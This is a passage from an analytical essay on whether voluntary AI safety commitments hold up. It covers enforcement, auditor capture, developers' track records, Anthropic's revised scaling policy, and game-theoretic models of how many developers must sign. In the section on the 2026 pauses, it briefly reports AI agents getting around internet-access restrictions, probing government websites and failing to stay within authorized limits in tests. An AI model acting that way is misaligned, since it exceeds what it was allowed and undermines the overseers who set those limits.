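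Penalties tend to come late. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9 per cent of its revenue in the previous year. That penalty is large by the standards of AI law, but it came seven years after the order, while in Gan's scenario three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months.

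On 30 September 2026, the day after companies signed the Accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier, so it can't have started as a way to enforce the Accord. As of early December, the FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over a broken AI safety promise, so it is still unclear how much legal force such a promise has.

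### The incentive to promise little

A developer that writes its own duties can choose ones it would have met anyway. This can't happen in Han and colleagues' model, because every signatory makes the same promise to play SAFE. But under SB 53, a developer can publish a weak framework, follow it and keep racing.

Heavier penalties can further discourage developers from making promises. Suppose a developer considers promising to wait for an outside test before every release, and that in one release out of 20 the wait would cost it $200 million. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the developer would break the promise in that case and pay the fine, at an average cost of $50,000 per release. If the fine is $1 billion, it would wait, at an average cost of $10 million per release. The larger fine would make the developer keep its promise, but it would also make the promise 200 times as expensive,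 giving the developer a stronger reason not to make it.

A published safety framework lets customers, employees and journalists compare developers, and a developer that weakens its framework has to do so in public. A specific promise backed by a penalty is also more believable than a vague one, so a careful developer can use it to stand out. Standing out helps the developer only if somebody rewards it, perhaps a hospital or bank that will buy only from companies with strict frameworks.

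A more dependable answer is to give the developer less control over what the rules say. Ayres and Braithwaite would have a regulator approve the rules, Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the outcomes, and the EU had outside experts write its code. All three approaches make weak promises harder to write, but they also require someone in government to know what an adequate promise would look like. Letting developers write their own rules was supposed to reduce the need for that knowledge.

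### Who watches the overseers

Private overseers depend on the industry for their income and often for their staff. Bova and colleagues warn that companies might reward a regulator for approving their systems, and that these rewards could outweigh anything the government offers if the prize for being first is large enough. A captured regulator may be worse than none, because its approval reassures people who would otherwise have acted.

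Bova and colleagues reply that a company would find it hard to collude with most of the regulators in a large market. But a company that can choose its regulator needs only one that is lenient. The model doesn't test this, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Licensing therefore has to remove regulators that companies choose for their leniency.

California's SB 813 addresses part of the problem. A verification organization may charge the developer a market rate, but its fee can't depend on the result, so a developer can't pay extra for a pass. By Bova and colleagues' reasoning, though, a flat fee gives an auditor no reason to invest in good tests, because a poor auditor earns the same fee and spends less. The threat of losing its status has to give the auditor that reason, much as vigilant pay does in the model, and the threat works only if the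 state learns about bad audits.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company afterward therefore still has a reason to judge it leniently.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture was to give public interest groups access to the same information as the regulator and the right to take a company to court themselves. AB 1405 takes a small step in that direction by letting anyone report an auditor for misconduct. But it requires the auditor to give its report only to the company it audited, so an outsider will rarely know there is anything to complain about.

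## Have AI developers kept promises that carried no penalty?

No regulator appears to have punished an AI developer for breaking a safety pledge, so the best evidence on whether developers keep their promises comes from those that carried no penalty. The first large set dates from July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included searching their own models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), reporting what their models can and can't do, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft.

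Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 76 per cent of the 480 cases and settled the rest with their coauthors.

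The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Scores also varied a great deal between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Mark AI-generated audio and images** | 92% |
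| **Report publicly on models** | 64% |
| **Research risks to society** | 55% |
| **Share information about dangers** | 53% |
| **Red-team models** | 35% |
| **Use AI on society's greatest challenges** | 35% |
| **Reward outsiders who report flaws** | 34% |
| **Protect model weights** | 17% |

The 17 per cent score for protecting model weights comes from the paper's abstract, which puts 11 companies at zero. The paper's table has 23 per cent because it gives Palantir full marks instead of the abstract's zero, but the commitment ranks last with either figure.

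The 92 per cent at the top is inflated because half of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images and received the points by default. Without those 32 points, the overall average would be 50 per cent instead of 53.

Companies did best on the commitments they had other reasons to keep. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

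### What the scores measure

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Companies also have a reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, because the details could help thieves.

Some scores may be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House text doesn't specify how much is enough.

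A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke its promise either. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any that companies had released by then, so they didn't apply to a company that never built one. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, and the commitments may not have covered some of those models.

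It is hard to tell what the companies would have done without the pledge. Many companies that mark AI-generated images, for instance, follow the standard of a coalition founded in 2021, two years before the pledge. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41 per cent. Perhaps the association helped its members keep their promises, or perhaps it attracted companies that already had large safety teams. Finding out would require scores for the same companies from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the pledge changed anything.

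More recently, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on their general safety practices in the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The grades reflect a panel's idea of good practice, so they are weak evidence of how many promises a company kept. But the companies at the top are the same ones that led the earlier ranking.

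### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

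Outsiders could check this promise because it had a deadline. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six signatories were not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. A year later, Williams and Freund still put the total at 12 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

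Even some of the ten had promised very little. xAI's document was a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that xAI had missed the deadline. xAI published the final version that August.

The best-known dispute concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a document on the model's safety about three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them. The text of the commitments doesn't settle the matter, because it requires "public transparency" about how a company puts them into practice but sets no deadline for reporting on a new model. It also allows a company to withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosure would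 outweigh the benefit to society.

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

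Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had promised to stop training models if necessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards for those with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

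There is some evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the safeguards for the third level, including software that screens users' questions and the model's answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky says he believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something like the policy, because the work needed help from busy teams across the company. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the later rewrite of the policy, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he also admits that he doesn't know whether the result was worth the effort.

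OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's announcement. A pledge that carries no penalty can therefore lead to real work, at least when the work is feasible and the cost is tolerable. Anthropic describes the cost of its third-level safeguards as reasonable.

Anthropic's promise to pause would have been much more expensive to keep. The company removed it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026, before any model had triggered it.

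### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, the first being that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Slower studies didn't help much, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an uncertain result was unlikely to persuade them.

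Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules, and doubted that one company alone could meet the policy's higher standards. The research organization RAND has called the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These reasons reflect the worry that a careful company that stops will fall behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Gan's labs refuse to slow down alone for the same reason.

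If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky describes feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not yet that capable, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. This matters for any commitment with a penalty, because a fine for failing to pause would presumably have increased the pressure. Han and colleagues' model can't show this effect, since it assumes that everyone knows what counts as SAFE.

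Version 3.0 replaces the pause with a public list of safety goals and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. The company calls the goals nonbinding and grades its own progress. It also keeps the third-level safeguards, whatever its rivals do. By 2 April it had met two of the goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic 2026). That's a good start, but the company met these goals in under six weeks, so they are little evidence of what it will do when a goal becomes expensive.

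Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it begins with looser requirements and tightens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This makes Anthropic a little like the committers in Han and colleagues' model, who play SAFE only with a partner who has also signed. However, no other company has signed anything with Anthropic.

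Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would abandon when it mattered. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing comparable reports.

### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

By the letter of the policy, Anthropic did not break its promise. The policy allowed revisions, and a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards in some circumstances. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

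Many people had understood the promise differently. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. The first commenter replied to this kind of defence that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and that argument is hard to answer.

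Removing the pause was the largest of several such changes. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late. The new version of the policy then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The company said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which may well be true.

The change of 14 May 2025 is more troubling. Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic first activated the standard that same month. The episode fits the blogger thezvi's complaint, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

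Frequent revision also makes a breach hard to establish. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write the safeguards for the fourth level before it reached the third. It activated the third-level safeguards in 2025, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined". But it had revised the policy three times between the promise and that activation, so anyone alleging a breach would first have to work out which version applied.

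A sanction for breach does not apply if a company revises its promise before acting against the original version. The Seoul commitments allow this, because a company's approach "may evolve" as long as it publishes its reasons, and California's SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks on similar terms. A heavier penalty for breach would give a developer a stronger reason to revise its promise instead of breaking it.

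In Han and colleagues' model, the agreement covers the whole race and neither side can change it partway through. A real agreement would need a rule on amendments to have the same effect. The rule could, for example, require the other signatories to approve any weakening, or keep the old terms in force for every model already in training.

A company that needs its rivals' permission to amend a promise could be stuck with a mistake in it for years. Karnofsky argues, for example, that Anthropic's old policy led it to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, possibly giving less attention to more ordinary security. Requiring permission therefore works best for promises simple enough to get right the first time, such as giving an outside evaluator access before release.

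### The pauses of 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down on its own without regulators. Yet six months later, two leading developers stopped some of their work, though no law or contract would have penalized them for continuing.

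According to Reuters, OpenAI said publicly on 7 August, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework. Reuters also reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

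In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, announcing that it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

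These were substantial acts of restraint, but it's less clear that the companies were keeping promises. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in August it did. Its pause therefore shows that a company can hold back without a promise in force, which is encouraging about the company but gives no reason to trust pledges more.

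OpenAI's case is more mixed. Its safety framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and at Seoul it promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't control. The August pause on Astra work and the shelved release are consistent with those promises. OpenAI reportedly shelved the release because of internal test results, so it seems to have acted before that model hurt anyone outside the company.

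The timing, however, suggests that both companies paused training mostly because of incidents. A company that stops because of a promise should stop when a model reaches a threshold, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Both companies instead paused after their models had attacked outsiders or escaped restrictions. By then, journalists, regulators and customers were asking what they would do about it, and carrying on as normal would have risked their reputations and perhaps new laws. A promise may still have helped by giving staff a standard to cite, but outsiders cannot separate its influence from that of the incidents.

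The August pauses also required relatively little sacrifice. By Gan's figures, a racing lab that fell two weeks behind would lose a little over 1 per cent of what it stood to win, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's, and a few weeks of partial restraint after an attack are consistent with his prediction. OpenAI's September pause is a better test because it was broader and had no fixed end, but OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume.

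## Would enough developers join?

A developer that keeps its commitments can make only its own models safer, so a voluntary commitment needs enough developers to sign it. Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments understates how hard this is because it has only two developers, so any agreement includes both or neither.

### One holdout among five

If one developer in ten refuses to sign, about 19 per cent of races between two developers include a holdout. The share rises to 41 per cent in races between five and 65 per cent in races between ten.

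The damage from a single refusal depends on how the signatories respond. The table shows average payoffs per round, excluding the market income, for five developers at a risk of 0.6 and the usual speed advantage of 1.5.

| | Each signatory | The holdout |
|---|---|---|
| **All five sign and play SAFE** | 20 | – |
| **Four sign and stay careful** | 0 | 60 |
| **Four sign but drop safety when the fifth refuses** | 12 | 12 |

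The holdout takes the whole prize, so careful signatories would earn more by dropping safety too. Han and colleagues include developers of this kind in their version of the race for larger groups, where those who follow the copying strategy switch to UNSAFE once anyone in the group has skipped safety. One reckless developer is then enough to make the other four skip safety, which raises the expected number of developers that suffer a disaster from 0.6 to 3.

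If the signatories stay careful, refusing to sign also becomes more tempting as the number of developers grows. With N developers, a lone holdout earns N × s × (1 − p_r) times what it would earn if everyone signed. At this level of risk, it earns 1.2 times as much with two developers and 3 times as much with five.

### When an agreement takes effect

The simplest protection is a rule that the agreement takes effect only if everyone signs. A developer that refuses then gets 12 instead of 20, because there are no careful developers for it to exploit. As with two developers, signing is better than refusing when the risk is above about 0.33, however many developers take part.

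Any one developer can block the agreement. It might underestimate the risk or dislike the terms, and it could demand concessions in return for signing.

Most global treaties need only a minimum number of members to take effect. *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, gives the threshold as 11 countries for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 55 for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and every negotiating party for a convention on the North-East Atlantic. Both protocols also required the members to account for a minimum share of the problem. Kyoto's members had to include industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI agreement could use a similar test based on computing power, so that a group of small developers couldn't bring it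 into force without any of the largest ones.

Developers could also make separate agreements with each rival. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) found that agreements between pairs lead to substantial cooperation if the cost of arranging them stays within certain limits. But a developer can't train the same model carefully for one rival and recklessly for another. Agreements between pairs are better suited to things a developer can give to one partner and withhold from another, such as warnings about security flaws.

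### An example with a minimum number of signatories

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts study minimum numbers in a public goods game, in which people pay for something that benefits the whole group. Suppose five people can each pay 10 into a fund. The fund multiplies the money by 2.5 and divides it equally among all five, including anyone who paid nothing. Each payment therefore gives 5 to every person, so someone who pays alone loses 5. If everyone pays, each person gains 15.

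Some of them now propose an agreement to pay that takes effect only if at least F people sign. Otherwise, the signatories pay nothing. The table shows what each person gains once an agreement is in force, before subtracting any cost of arranging it.

| Number of signatories | Each signatory | Each holdout |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | −5 | 5 |
| **2** | 0 | 10 |
| **3** | 5 | 15 |
| **4** | 10 | 20 |
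| **5** | 15 | – |

If F is 4 and three people have signed, the next person to sign gets 10 instead of nothing. But once four have signed, the last person gets 20 by staying out and only 15 by signing. The agreement will probably end up with four members, and everyone would prefer to be the one outside it. If F is 5, the temptation to stay out disappears because the last person gets 15 by signing and nothing otherwise.

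How high does F have to be for such agreements to spread? Han and colleagues again use risk dominance, which in a larger group compares each strategy's total payoff across every possible mix of the two. If F is 4, a signatory gets 10 in a group with four signatories and 15 in a group with five, a total of 25. A holdout gets 20 when the other four sign and nothing otherwise. Signing therefore wins. If F is 3, the totals are 30 for signatories and 35 for holdouts, so holding out wins. In general, signing can win only if

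r + F ≥ N + 1,

where r is the number by which the fund multiplies the money and N is the size of the group. With r = 2.5 and N = 5, F has to be at least 4.

The people who propose an agreement also share the cost of arranging it. In this example, if the total cost exceeds about 6.6, people who sign whenever somebody else organizes outcompete those who organize. In the simulations, the most successful minimum was higher when the fund multiplied the money by less and when agreements cost more to arrange.

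Han and colleagues also studied agreements that last for many rounds, where signatories who discover cheaters must decide whether to carry on. Signatories could be lenient in short agreements. In one case where at least four developers had to sign for the agreement to start, signatories needed to insist on four actual contributors only when it lasted more than about 40 rounds.

### Why a race needs more signatures

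In the fund example, four signatories still gain 10 each when the fifth person stays out, but in the race they get nothing. With those race payoffs, any minimum below five leaves careful signatories no better off than if everyone raced, unless something stops the holdout from winning.

A holdout can't win if it is slow enough. When skipping safety makes a holdout 1.5 times as fast, it still loses if its normal speed is less than two-thirds of the signatories' speed. A holdout with the same normal speed as the signatories also loses if it starts after they have finished more than a third of the race. An agreement may therefore need only the front-runners, though their lead might not last if others can copy their methods. A holdout that is too slow to win can still cause a disaster.

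Signatories might instead limit what a holdout gains. *Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2015) compares two responses to a player who hasn't signed. The others can refuse to contribute, or they can pay to restrict that player's share of the benefits. Restriction led to more contributions, especially in larger groups. In the fund example, signing becomes the better choice if the restriction takes more than 5 of the holdout's 20. In the five-way race, it would have to take more than 40 of the holdout's 60.

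### What people choose in experiments

People are often willing to join a group that can punish them, though they may need to see it working first. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Members could pay into their group's fund, which multiplied the money by 1.6 and shared it among everyone in the group. In one group, members could also pay 1 to make another member lose 3 or to give another member 1.

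Only about a third of participants chose the group with penalties at first. By the end, more than 90 per cent were in it and contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nearly nothing.

This is encouraging, but each fund benefited only its own group, so people who avoided the penalties couldn't gain from the contributions of those who accepted them. An AI developer that refuses to sign, by contrast, can profit from its rivals' caution. Participants also had 30 rounds in which to change their minds, while AI developers may race only once.

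In an experiment reported in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let people who stayed out of an institution share its benefits. People in groups of four first said whether they wanted to join the institution, which would make its members contribute fully to a public good. Those who wanted to join then voted on whether to set it up, and a single vote against blocked it. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four people in one version and 0.65 in another.

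When each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player, three members who each put in a point get back 1.2, so they gain by setting up the institution without the fourth person. The outsider does better still, because he keeps his own point and also gets the 1.2. At a return of 0.65, two members are enough, since each gets back 1.3. People who cared only about their own earnings would therefore accept some free-riding.

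Many participants voted against institutions that left somebody outside, and most of the institutions they did set up included all four people. Groups that could form an institution still contributed and earned more than groups that couldn't. But the result suggests a problem for agreements with a minimum number of signatories, because people may turn down a profitable agreement when an outsider would profit more. A government or a company's board might well feel the same way about a foreign rival that stayed out.

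Two other experiments, which Han, Pereira and Lenaerts summarize, support making promises binding. Chen and Komorita (1994) found that group members contributed a lot when they could make a binding agreement beforehand and little when the agreement didn't bind them. Cherry and McEvoy (2013) had people who joined an agreement pay a deposit, which they got back only if they contributed. Contributions were substantial when the deposit was large enough. Neither experiment charged people for setting up the agreement, so both probably make joining look easier than it is.

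Starting small may also help. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) found evidence that people contribute more when they can commit in small steps, because they don't risk contributing far more than everyone else. Most participants were willing to contribute if others contributed similar amounts. AI developers might likewise find it easier to start with a less demanding commitment, such as letting in an outside evaluator, than with a promise to pause.

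### The chemical industry's warning

Companies also join voluntary programmes for reasons that have little to do with keeping the promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's main trade association in the United States adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. Every member of the association had to take part, but companies didn't have to be members.

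Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join. Members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies did, and there were signs that they reduced it more slowly. In those years the programme had no explicit penalty for members that didn't comply.

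A heavy polluter has more to gain from a good reputation than a clean company does, so an environmental programme without penalties can attract poor performers. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found that Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters, while a forestry programme that expelled companies for breaking its rules did not. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, but Han and colleagues' model also predicts that a penalty for breach discourages companies from signing if they intend to cheat.

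Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that the programme cut accidents by about 69 per cent.

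One explanation is that an accident destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly hurts the neighbours. AI developers that join a commitment might similarly work hard to prevent the theft of their models and do less about dangers to everyone else.

The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s. The pollution estimates cover 1988 to 2001, so they can't show whether the audits improved the programme.

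### Two promises about evaluators

Leading AI developers came closest to joining one another's commitments in September 2026. Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded without making a commitment. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was right but the details needed work.

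Amodei's promise did not depend on anyone else's, and neither promise set a penalty. Evaluators take up staff time and could leak secrets, but they don't force a company to stop training, so this step was probably easier to match than a pause would have been.

Anthropic acted within five weeks, announcing on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to Infobae's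 *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

These terms are good, though so far only METR has them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic, using ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

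| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to and can withhold some information |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
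| **METR at OpenAI** | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI offers evaluators extensive access, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where an assessment needs them, but less than an employee would have. One critic told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

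Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the less demanding White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's commitment. OpenAI was under some outside pressure, however, because California sued it over its safety incidents at about the same time.

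Altman could make the same promise as Amodei without doing what Anthropic did, because the two companies never signed a common text. METR proposed terms on 14 October, a month after both promises, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Each company negotiated its own version, and a developer that joins on weaker terms is still partly holding out.

More developers might accept evaluators if someone asked them to sign a specific text. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in an earlier assessment by METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. That was a pilot, so taking part didn't commit them to anything permanent.

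### Developers abroad and open models

Even if every American company signed, developers in other countries could refuse. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead over China, and he thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

The race model gives some support for relying on a lead, since careful signatories can still win if they start far enough ahead. But their lead shrinks every round they play SAFE and the other developer doesn't. An agreement meant to keep Chinese developers behind also gives those developers little reason to sign, so it may make them more likely to hold out, which is what its members fear.

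Rivalry doesn't rule out an agreement with China. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the two governments controlled them directly. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments, though it was missing from METR's list.

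Open-weight developers let anyone download their models. They can promise to test a model before releasing it, but they can't promise to monitor or withdraw it afterwards, because they don't control the copies. Users can also remove its safeguards. Open-weight developers therefore can't honestly sign a commitment that requires control after release unless they stop publishing their weights.

Separate terms for open models could allow more of their developers to join. These terms might require stricter tests before release, since the developer can't correct a mistake later. Without such terms, signatories that slow down may lose customers to free models from developers that never signed. Even an open-model developer that is behind in the race can weaken the agreement this way, by making restraint more expensive for every signatory.

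### Giving developers a reason to sign

Governments could buy AI only from signatories, insurers could charge signatories less, and chip suppliers could serve them first. How large these benefits must be to persuade enough developers to join depends heavily on when the agreement takes effect.

If the other four developers stay careful regardless, the last one expects 60 from holding out and 20 from signing. The benefits of signing would have to be worth more than 40 a round, or 40 per cent of the prize, and government contracts are unlikely to come close. If the agreement takes effect only when everyone signs, a developer that understands the risk needs no inducement. One that believes the risk is 0.2 instead of 0.6 expects 24 from racing and 20 from signing, so a benefit worth slightly more than 4 would be enough. Modest inducements are therefore most useful for winning over the last few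 doubters, and they can't make up for an agreement that lets a holdout take the prize.

The experience of Responsible Care suggests that developers should get these benefits only if they keep the promise as well as sign it. A government that buys from every signatory would attract developers that want the contracts but don't intend to be careful. Insurance is better here because an insurer that pays for accidents has its own reason to check whether developers are careful. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are few for serious AI accidents. The worst disasters might also cost more than any insurer could pay.

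Access to computing power could make a bigger difference because it affects speed. In the race model, a holdout with a speed of 1.5 loses to careful signatories if a shortage of chips slows it by more than a third. In practice, progress doesn't depend on chips alone, and a developer with its own supply wouldn't be affected. Signatories that jointly cut off a rival's supplies could also break competition law, so a government would probably have to set the condition. Many developers would then lose so much by refusing to sign that the commitment would be voluntary mostly in name.

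## Can a broken commitment be detected and punished?

A developer that signs a commitment to win government contracts or chips may still break it. In the commitment model, Han and colleagues assume that the developer's partner notices the first UNSAFE round at once and that the cheater then races more slowly. Real developers can't watch their rivals' training runs, and they have no direct way to slow a rival down.

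### How soon someone has to notice

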